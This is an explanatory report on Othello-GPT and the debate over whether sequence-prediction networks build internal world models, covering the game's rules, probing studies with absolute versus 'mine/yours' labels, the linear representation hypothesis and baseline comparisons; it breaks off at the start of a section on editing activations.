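# Othello-GPT and the dispute over world models in sequence predictors

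## What is Othello-GPT, and what is in dispute?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to study a question about language models, the much larger networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Language models can do many things that nobody trained them to do directly, and researchers disagree about how. A language model might rely on surface statistics, meaning correlations among the symbols in its data that do not reflect the process producing them. Or it might have a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data that the network keeps up to date and uses.

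Whether a sequence predictor learns a world model is hard to test with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind each sentence. Othello is easier to test because its "world" is a board of 64 squares, and a short program can work out the position from the moves. Othello-GPT receives only the moves, but Li and colleagues found that they could read the position from the network's internal activity. Others have since argued that the network computes the position through many local rules of thumb, and that "world model" is a poor description of this.

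### The game

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The line may be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The mover then flips every trapped disc to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

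Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers, so C4 lies directly below B4. The game starts with four discs in the centre. If Black opens on D6, the new disc and the one on D4 trap White's disc on D5, which turns black. White replies on C6 and takes D5 back along the diagonal from C6 to E4. Black then plays C5 and recaptures D5 down the column from C5 to E5.

| Move | What flips | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
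|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black D6 | D5 to black | D4, D5, D6, E5 | E4 |
| White C6 | D5 to white | D4, D6, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| Black C5 | D5 to black | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

The written record of this opening is "D6, C6, C5". D5 does not appear in it, although the disc there has changed colour three times and its colour affects which moves are legal next. White now has two legal moves, C4 and E6, but would have six if D5 were white: B5, C4, D3, D7, E6 and F5.

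The state of the game is everything that determines which moves are legal next. In Othello, that is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. The list of moves doesn't record passes, so working out whose turn it is takes more than counting the moves.

### The network and its training

Most earlier work on Othello aimed at choosing good moves, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), but Othello-GPT was not trained to do this. It treats a game as a sentence and each move as a word, with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for every square except the four occupied at the start. The network receives each word only as an index number, such as 4 for A4 or 58 for H6, and nothing in the input indicates that these are squares or that any two of them are neighbours. By contrast, Li and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program,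 had the basic structure of the board and the rules built in.

The task is next-token prediction. Given the first moves of a game, the network assigns a probability to each of the 60 words, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. The penalty for one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that move.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list. This vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Each of the eight layers has two parts, attention and a bank of neurons. Attention has eight "heads" that work in parallel and bring in information from earlier positions in the list, never from later ones. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in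 the stream. Its output stays near zero unless that sum is large enough, and it adds its own fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that output. After the eighth layer, a final set of weighted sums turns the vector into 60 scores, which become the probabilities.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT. They trained the synthetic model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship model on human tournament games from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. They used 80% of the combined 140,526 tournament games for training, or about 112,000. The synthetic model had nearly 180 times as many training games.

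The two data sets also pose different prediction problems. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) notes that players in the synthetic games choose uniformly among the legal moves. Strategy is therefore irrelevant, and the best possible predictor spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. After D6, C6, C5, it would assign one half to C4, one half to E6 and zero to every other square. With *n* legal moves, the lowest average penalty is log *n*, and a network that had the board state and the rules could reach it exactly. In the championship games, a predictor does better if it can also guess which legal move a strong player would choose.

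Li and colleagues tested the networks on partial games not used in training, checking whether the move each network rated most probable was legal. This top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained copy of the network. The test is lenient in that it ignores everything below the top choice, so a network could pass by finding one legal move each time. The championship model had both far less training data and a different kind of data, so the gap between the two trained models can't be attributed to either difference alone.

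Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games. Common estimates put the size of Othello's game tree near 10^58, so 20 million games cover almost none of it. For a more direct check, they generated a new set of 20 million games that left out one of Black's four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4). No game in the set began with C5, which removed a quarter of the tree. A new network trained on this set had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data.

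This rules out the idea that the network looks up whole games, but it doesn't rule out smaller shortcuts. Li and colleagues note that different lists of moves can lead to the same board. In the opening above, for example, C5, C6, D6 ends in the same position as D6, C6, C5. Games in the withheld quarter can therefore reach the same position as games in the training data after three moves. A local rule about which recent moves make C4 available would also apply to games the network had not seen.

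### Probes and interventions

Error rates describe what comes out of the network. To find out what happens on the way, researchers use two tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activity. The researcher records the residual stream vector at some layer over many games, along with the real board each time, and trains the probe to predict, say, whether D5 is black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the vector's 512 numbers. It computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the vector, *W* is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can detect more complex patterns. This makes its results harder to interpret, because a strong enough probe might do part of the work of computing the board itself. Li and colleagues needed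 a nonlinear probe to recover the board well, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later did so with linear probes.

In an intervention, researchers change the network's activity during a computation and observe how the output changes. After the moves D6, C6, C5, a researcher could alter the vector until the probe classifies D5 as white, then run the remaining layers without changing the list of moves. If those layers use the information the probe detects, probability should spread from C4 and E6 to all six squares that would be legal with a white disc on D5. If the output does not change, the probe has detected information that the network doesn't use to choose a move.

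### Where the two readings come from

The dispute predates Othello-GPT, and each side already had a case. Proponents of the heuristics reading assume by default that a successful sequence predictor relies on correlations and heuristics (local rules that are often but not always right) until someone shows that it does more. Proponents of the world-model reading assume by default that such a predictor represents the process behind its data.

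Bender and Koller (2020) give the most careful early statement of the sceptical position in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, so meaning always links language to something outside it. They argue that a system trained only on form, that is, strings of symbols, cannot learn that relation, however many strings it is trained on.

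Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and eventually it can stand in for one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't send a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" to an actual stick.

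Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is closer to Othello. They imagine a language model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to execute a program. They consider this test absurdly unfair because, they argue, the code alone does not contain the information about how to run it. A list of Othello moves is a bit like a program, and the board position is the result of running it. Taken literally, the argument suggests that a network trained only on move lists should have no way to work out the board position.

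The analogy is imperfect, though, because the position on the board determines which moves are legal, so every list of moves carries indirect evidence about positions. Bender and Koller similarly concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial access to what programs do. They also accept that language models pick up an incomplete but useful reflection of meaning. A representation of the board inside Othello-GPT would therefore count against the strongest form of their argument without refuting their view of language. Whether it would amount to understanding is a separate dispute.

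Experiments supported this side too. Bender and Koller cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, a language model that had done well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT succeeded largely by checking how much the two sentences overlapped in words and phrases. On examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored well below chance. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, and that its output rests on no model of the world.

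On the other side, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer only on chess moves. Each move was written as the starting square followed by the destination, so "f1b5" moves a piece from f1 to b5. The network can then be tested by giving it the game so far, adding "f1", and seeing which destination it predicts. To be reliably legal, its predictions have to reflect both what kind of piece is on f1 and which squares other pieces block.

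After training on 200,000 games, the network named a legal destination 97.7% of the time in positions 51 to 100 moves into games whose openings it had not seen, compared with 74.0% after training on 15,000 games. With the larger training set, accuracy fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a piece that could move but that the human player did not move next. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data, since people play moves that make sense and the network therefore had little reason to learn the pointless legal ones. In a variant where some training moves also included a letter for the type of piece, they could test whether the network could locate a piece. It gave a correct square 99.6% of the time, even for pieces the player did not move next.

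These behavioural results are impressive, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine how the network represented the board. Chess notation also makes part of the task easy. To find out what stands on b5, one can usually trace a single piece back through the list of moves, for example to its starting square on f1. An Othello disc never moves, but its colour can change because of moves elsewhere on the board, so Othello is the more demanding test in this respect, despite its simpler rules. Researchers still use chess for the same purpose, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) expands it into a benchmark of ten million games.

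In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) took BART and T5, two language models already trained on large collections of ordinary text, and trained them further on short texts about simple situations. One set of texts describes people draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other follows a player through a text adventure with keys, chests and doors. The researchers then used linear probes to try to recover, from the models' internal representations, facts that the text implies but doesn't state, such as that a chest is empty once the player has taken out the key, the only item in it.

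The probe did better on T5 than on networks with random weights, but its results were uneven. It recovered every fact about the situation from T5 in 53.8% of the adventure texts and 14.3% of the beaker texts, compared with at most 11.3% and 0.4% from the random networks. When each beaker is scored separately, the advantage is smaller, at 75.5% correct for T5 and 64.9% for a random network.

Li, Nye and Andreas found firmer evidence by intervening on the model's encodings. They took a text in which someone drains one beaker and replaced the model's encoding of a second beaker with its encoding from another text, in which someone drains that second beaker. The result corresponded to a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. After the swap, 75.4% of T5's continuations made sense with both beakers empty, compared with at most 37.9% without it. The researchers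 described the representations as approximate and error-prone, and noted that these worlds contained only a handful of objects.

### What one would expect inside Othello-GPT

If the world-model reading is right, the residual stream should contain something like a board, with a value for each square that changes when discs flip. Over the three moves of the example, the value for D5 should change to black, then white, then black again, though D5 is not in the vocabulary. Editing that value should change the predicted moves. Because the move sequences "D6, C6, C5" and "C5, C6, D6" end in the same position with White to play, the network should respond to both in the same way.

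If Othello-GPT relies on heuristics, we would expect to find features of the move list itself, such as which squares have already come up, which moves are recent, and which moves tend to follow others. One such rule is "C5 and C6 are taken and C4 is free, so C4 is a good bet", which happens to be right in the example. Many such rules together might work well in common positions and fail in unusual ones. They could easily produce different predictions for the two move orders. A probe would still have some success, because a square is occupied if it was full at the start or has appeared in the list, regardless of captures. The colours would be harder to recover because they depend on captures.

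A few crude rules probably could not achieve an error rate as low as 0.01%, but the network could have learned many rules, or more refined ones. In principle, a "bag of heuristics", many local rules whose outputs add up, could work out the colour of every square. The network would then contain both a representation of the board and a bag of heuristics, and much of the later disagreement is about what to call that.

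### Five questions in one

The question "Does Othello-GPT have a world model?" combines at least five questions. The list and its order are this report's own and don't come from any single paper.

1. Does the network's activity contain the state? Probes bear on this, provided that they do clearly better on the trained network than on a random one or on the raw list of moves.

2. Does the network use it? A fact can be present in the activity and make no difference to the output. Interventions are the main test, and the change in output has to match the edited board. Mere disruption would prove little.

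3. Does a compact procedure compute it? A programmer would write one capture rule and apply it in every direction from every square. A network might instead have separate rules for D5, for E4 and for particular runs of moves, and still get nearly every position right. Telling these apart means tracing the computation through attention heads and neurons.

4. Does the network behave as if there were one underlying state? Two lists that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations, and lists that lead to different positions should come apart wherever the rules say so. This is a matter of behaviour, and one can test it without looking inside.

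5. Does the state guide the learning of new tasks? Suppose someone trains the network a little further on a different task with the same boards. If it generalises from a few examples according to the position, the state is part of its inductive bias, the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when examples are scarce. If it generalises according to superficial features of the list, then the board may serve the original task and little else.

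If the answer to the first question is yes, the network has a world model only in a weak sense, closer to a record of the board than to a model of the game. The working definition at the start also requires a yes to the second question, and evidence that the network updates the record as discs flip. A world model like a human player's, with a single board and a few rules that the player could apply to a new puzzle, requires a yes to all five. A network could meet some of these requirements and not others. For example, it could represent D5 correctly after either move order and rely on that representation when predicting White's reply, but work out the state of D5 with one set of rules for games that open on D6 and a very different set for games that open on C5.

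## Does the network's activity contain the board position?

A list of Othello moves determines the board position, so any network that preserves the list in its activity contains the board in a loose sense. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves and work out the board itself. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the board, unless the probe is too simple to do this or its score beats what is possible without the trained network. Much of the argument about Othello-GPT's board is over how simple the probe has to be and which comparison is fair.

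### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream vector *x* after each of the eight layers, asking whether a particular square was black, white or empty. They compared the linear probe, softmax(*Wx*), with a slightly more powerful nonlinear one that has two layers:

p(*x*) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

Here *W*₂ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and *W*₁ combines what is left. The ReLU step lets the probe detect relations between numbers, such as whether two have the same sign, which a single weighted sum can't. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of their recorded vectors and measured its error on the other 20%.

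The probe results need to be compared with a baseline that ignores the network and always answers "empty". Li and colleagues give this baseline's error as 52.95% in their main text but 47% in a footnote. The main text is correct. The board starts with 60 empty squares and each move fills one, so over a full game an average of about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. Always answering "empty" is therefore right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53%. The footnote seems to give the accuracy instead of the error.

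The table shows the error rates, in per cent, for the two trained networks and for a network with random weights.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Championship | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | Synthetic | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | Random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
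| Nonlinear | Championship | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonlinear | Synthetic | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly. Their error on the synthetic model never fell below 20%, or about 13 wrong squares per board, and was only five to seven percentage points lower than on the random network. The nonlinear probes had an error of just 1.7% on the synthetic model after layer 7, or about one wrong square per board. On the random network their error stayed at about 26%, hardly better than that of the linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the synthetic model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

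Probes recovered the board much less accurately from the championship model. The lowest error rate for nonlinear probes was 9.4%, or about six of the 64 squares, which is consistent with that model's more frequent illegal moves.

The random network is a check on whether the two-layer probe works out the board itself. If the probe could do this from any scrambled record of the moves, it should have done well on the random network too, and it didn't. But the check is incomplete, because training might make simple facts about the moves, such as who placed which disc, much easier to read than they are in a random network. A probe could then combine those facts into something close to a board that the network itself never assembled.

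### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described how he came to look for a simpler answer. He distrusted the nonlinear probes because it is hard to know whether such a probe reads information already in the network's activity or computes it. While examining individual neurons in the synthetic model, he noticed that some were active on every other move, on odd-numbered moves in some games and even-numbered moves in others. One neuron responded on Black's turns when a certain square was white and its diagonal neighbour was black, and on White's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the first square held an opponent's disc and the neighbour held a disc belonging to the player to move.

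This suggested that the network represents discs as mine or yours, whereas Li and colleagues had trained their probes to label them black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea systematically by changing only the labels. A linear probe of the same synthetic model reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels mine, yours and empty, but only about 75% with black, white and empty. A nonlinear probe using the black, white and empty labels reached 98.7%. A baseline that always guessed each square's most common content at that point in the game reached 61.8%.

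Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same contrast, with accuracy of at most 99.5% for the relative labels and 75.8% for the absolute ones. Li and colleagues' linear probes had scored closer to 80% on the absolute labels, so scores evidently vary by a few points between studies, but that variation is far too small to explain a gap of more than twenty points.

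The labels matter this much even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set into the other. After the opening D6, C6, C5, for example, the square D5 holds a black disc and White is to move, so the disc is "yours". If White now plays C4, the move captures C5 and D4 but leaves D5 black. Black is then to move, so the relative label of the disc on D5 changes to "mine".

The translation is a multiplication. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour *c* of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then *c* = *m* × *t*:

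| Disc | *m* | To move | *t* | *c* = *m* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | +1 | Black | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Yours | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 | White |
| Mine | +1 | White | −1 | −1 | White |
| Yours | −1 | White | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose the residual stream contains *m* and *t* as separate numbers. A linear probe for colour has to choose weights *a* and *b* and a constant *d* so that *am* + *bt* + *d* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

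*a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0

Adding these gives 2*d* > 0. The two white cases require

−*a* + *b* + *d* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *d* < 0

Adding these gives 2*d* < 0. No number *d* satisfies both, so no weighted sum gets all four cases right, however much data the probe has.

A linear probe can still detect which squares are empty, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 53%, or about 73% overall. The measured accuracy of 75% is barely higher, so the absolute linear probe seems to detect which squares are occupied and little else.

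A two-layer probe can do the multiplication with two hidden units:

*c* = ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1

If *m* and *t* have the same sign, one of the ReLU terms equals 2 and the result is +1. Otherwise both terms are zero and the result is −1. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something similar. If so, the worry that the probe was computing part of the board position itself was justified, but that part was small. The probe combined each disc's owner with whose turn it was, and the network had already computed the captures.

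Nanda checked this explanation directly by training one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move, both with the ordinary black and white labels. Within each set *t* never changes, so colour is either *m* or its negative, and a linear probe should succeed. Both probes were nearly perfect. They had learned almost exactly opposite directions, and a probe trained on Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns if its answers for black and white were swapped.

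The relative description suits the task because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can apply the same weights on every turn, whereas one that stored "black" and "white" would need two versions of each rule. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found attention heads that fit this description, some attending only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found the same two types, which made up almost all the heads in layers 2 to 4 of the network they trained.

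### The linear representation hypothesis

A "feature" in this literature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the disc on D5 is mine". According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of numbers, and the network's activity vector contains more of that pattern when the feature is present. The idea became well known through word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and counts 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

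Nanda expected the hypothesis to hold because transformers consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Every neuron and attention head reads the residual stream through weighted sums, so any of them can use a feature that has its own direction. If the network stored colours in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read, later layers would have to decode them before using them.

Li and colleagues' results looked like a counterexample. Linear probes failed but nonlinear probes succeeded, and editing the activity with them changed the predicted moves, so the nonlinear probes had clearly found something the network used. Either the network represented the board in a truly nonlinear way, or it represented something else linearly and the probes computed the colours from that. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had gone on record predicting the second before anyone knew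 the answer. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the first, and he later co-authored the paper that established the linear result.

The hypothesis gained support from this episode because it had correctly predicted a result that well-informed people disagreed about and that could easily have gone the other way. Nanda himself called the result moderate evidence.

A sceptic could reply that the hypothesis is too easy to rescue, because if a linear probe fails for one set of labels, its defenders can keep trying others until one works. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg discuss a version of this problem. A network that computes gravity might store the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and it isn't obvious which description is more natural. The labels "mine" and "yours"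 seem less arbitrary, because the rules of the game refer to the player to move and the opponent, and one change of labels fixed the problem for the whole board. Still, nobody had specified these labels in advance, since Olah had predicted only that some linear description existed.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. They cite counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. The weak form is too easy to satisfy, since a few positive examples make it true and no single failure can refute it.

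Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation makes sense only for a stated network, location, feature and data set. In Othello-GPT, one of their examples, only the relative board passes a linear test, although the relative and absolute boards carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related argument that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

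*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates two further claims. The first is that the network builds its vector by adding up a direction for each feature, and the second is that a weighted sum can recover each feature from that vector. The probe results on Othello-GPT directly support only the second claim. Interventions, in which researchers add directions to the vector and observe the predicted moves, are a better test of the first.

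### What else linear probes can read

In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, a linear probe using relative labels recovered the board with 90.8% accuracy after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth onwards. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could tell empty squares from occupied ones even earlier, with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it. This makes sense, because finding the occupied squares only requires collecting the moves so far.

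Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also trained linear probes to find the discs that the latest move had flipped. The best probe had an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. They had not expected the network to represent flips. A program could update the board by applying each move's flips to the previous position, but a transformer with eight layers can't repeat that step up to 60 times in a row.

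The board recovered by the relative probes is less accurate late in the game, and the network's predictions also get worse then. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the synthetic model gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking only its top choice. That total rose as games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba mainly studied whether the network's activity reflects the rules as well as the position. They sorted illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that capture nothing, and those that would be legal for the opponent. Linear probes of the residual stream after layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the three kinds of violation. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83, where −1 means exactly opposite.

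Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without training a probe on labelled examples, by measuring how far the residual stream vector travels from one move to the next. When one illegal and one legal move were picked at random, the distance was larger for the illegal move about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is weak, and the values for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. They leave open whether any of these directions affects what the network does.

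The relative encoding also appears in networks trained on other rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of Othello and on mixtures of variants. In every case, linear probes could classify squares as mine, yours or empty, though less accurately in early layers and in the networks trained on mixtures.

Hazineh and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head, and it predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. The relative board was about as readable in one-layer networks as after the first layer of deeper ones. When the researchers altered that board, however, the one-layer networks' predictions did not change accordingly. A linear probe can therefore be around 90% accurate even when the network does not use the board the probe has found. A four-layer network with one head per layer behaved much like the full model.

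### Structure among the directions

The standard linear probe classifies each of the 64 squares separately as mine, yours or empty. It learns 192 directions, one for each combination of square and content, and nothing in its design relates "D5 is mine" to "D6 is mine" or to "D5 is yours". A player would see each of these as a combination of a square and a colour.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the 192 directions break down in this way. Their probe learns one short vector **r** for each square and another, **f**, for each of mine, yours and empty. It also learns a fixed linear map that turns the residual stream vector into a small table of numbers, **B**. The score for a particular content on a particular square is

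score = **r**ᵀ**Bf**

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each content, this probe reached 99% accuracy. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 in the ordinary linear probe. At any moment **B** contains 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, so the whole board fits into 104 weighted sums of the residual stream. The content vectors vary mainly along an axis that separates empty from occupied squares, and the other axis separates mine from yours.

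The researchers also compressed the ordinary linear probe by a standard method, since any set of directions with some redundancy can be compressed. At the same size as the new probe, it was only 85% accurate, and it needed about one and a half times as many numbers to return to 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because the researchers trained it in its compressed form but compressed the ordinary probe only after training, but it still suggests that separating squares from contents captures something real about the directions.

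The vectors for the squares reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, and most of the rest belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The input doesn't specify which squares are adjacent, so this layout must come from the training games or the probe.

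Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried to rule out the probe as the source of the layout. They trained the same kind of probe on artificial vectors that encoded real game positions but used a random pattern for each combination of square and content. Distances on the board then explained 24% of the variation. They also trained a probe on boards where the colour of each square was random, and the figure was 3%. Most of these boards were probably impossible in a real game. So regularities in real games and the design of the probe account for some of the layout, but apparently not all of it.

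The researchers claim only that Othello-GPT's directions can be described as keeping squares and colours apart, not that the network itself does so. They had to know what structure to look for before building the probe. Still, the finding makes it harder to see the network's board as 64 unrelated facts.

Nanda estimated that representing the board with two directions per square would use 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream, or a quarter of them. He thought using this much space made sense for a network whose only task is to find legal moves, and suggested that cruder heuristics would need much less where lower accuracy is good enough. He gave the championship model, which represents the board less well, as a possible example.

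### How much the moves give away

All these scores are open to the objection that a probe may do well because simple facts about the input already predict most of the answer. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, and a disc often still has the colour of the player who placed it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure this. One first chooses a restricted set of simple facts about the input. The floor *F* is the best score that a predictor can reach from those facts alone, without access to the network. The ceiling *C* is the best score that the full input allows. The headroom is the difference, *C* − *F*. If a probe of the network scores *R*, the share of the headroom it recovers is

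*U* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

A value of 1 means the probe recovers everything the input determines, 0 means it does no better than the simple facts, and a negative value means it does worse. For Othello, the scores are accuracies, and the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

Garg tested the released synthetic model on 1,000 new random games, using three sets of simple facts. The smallest set contains only the move number and the location of the square. The next adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move. The largest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago. None of the sets includes captures, so the largest shows the board as it would look if discs never flipped. After White plays C4 in the earlier example, that set would still show C5 as black, although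 White has just captured it.

| Source of the prediction | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Who placed each disc, and when, added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe of the network | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe of the network | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Knowing who placed each disc is thus enough for an accuracy of 0.80 on the absolute labels. The linear probe, at 0.74, falls below that floor:

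*U* = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30

A negative score means that this probe's accuracy gives no reason to think the network tracks captures, because someone who ignored captures could do better. It doesn't show that the network has lost information. The nonlinear probe recovers (0.89 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 45% of the headroom, and the linear probe with the relative labels recovers 92%.

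The first comparison may have been unfair because Garg's floor came from decision trees, which can combine facts in ways that a linear probe cannot. Garg therefore repeated the test with linear predictors throughout. The floor for the absolute labels dropped to 0.76 and the score rose to −0.07, which leads to the same conclusion. Garg also gave a linear predictor the facts about who placed each disc, then added the network's activity. Adding the activity did not improve accuracy for the absolute labels, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for the relative labels.

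The nonlinear probe's 45% needs more caution because Garg's probes learned from only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original work, and Garg describes their scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 92% of the headroom above a floor of 80%. The comparison is rough because the probes and test games differ, but it suggests that the 45% reflects the difficulty of learning the absolute labels from limited data more than it reflects board information missing from the network's activity.

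Garg's floor also shows that the random network was a lenient control. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was about 74% accurate on the random network, six points below what one can get from knowing only who placed each disc. A probe could therefore beat the random network comfortably without reflecting any captures. Their linear probe of the synthetic model was just under 80% accurate, which is about the accuracy possible without information about captures.

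The relative probes on one-layer networks were about 91% accurate, compared with a floor of 81%, so they closed roughly half the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Even one layer seems to provide some information about captures, though again the figures come from different studies. Cao and colleagues' probes for illegal moves still need such a floor, because a probe could detect some illegal moves without any knowledge of the board. A move to an occupied square, for instance, usually repeats a move already in the list.

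The result for the relative labels is the strongest evidence that the synthetic model's activity contains the board, because it is hard to explain unless the network accounts for captures. But the result depends on which facts count as simple. Garg points out that adding approximate rules for captures would raise the floor and reduce the scores. A network that worked out captures from many such rules could still score above the present floor, and a probe of the finished board could not distinguish it from a network that used a single general procedure.

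## Does the network use the board when it chooses a move?

A network can contain information that plays no part in its output. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe may pick up a leftover from an earlier step or a by-product of another calculation. Nanda raised this worry about Othello-GPT's board. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) describe it as a gap between reading and writing, because a probe that reads a network's state well may be useless for changing what the network does. For example, probes could read the board in the one-layer Othello networks, but editing it did not change the networks' moves to match.

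*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sets out the usual account, in which the full-size network first updates its representation of the board, then uses that representation to predict legal moves. Interventions test the second step.

### Editing one square

In the earlier example of an intervention, a researcher edits the network's activity after D6, C6, C5 until the probe's output shows a white disc on D5. On the edited board, White has six legal moves instead of two.

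The researcher then compares these *N* = 6 legal moves with the six moves that the network now rates most probable. If the network's six included C3 in place of F5, that would count as two errors, one for including an illegal move and one for missing a legal move. Both lists have *N* entries, so errors always come in pairs. As a baseline, the researcher scores the unedited network's predictions against the edited board.

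Li and colleagues made their edits by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights of the network and the probe stay fixed and the vector *x* changes:

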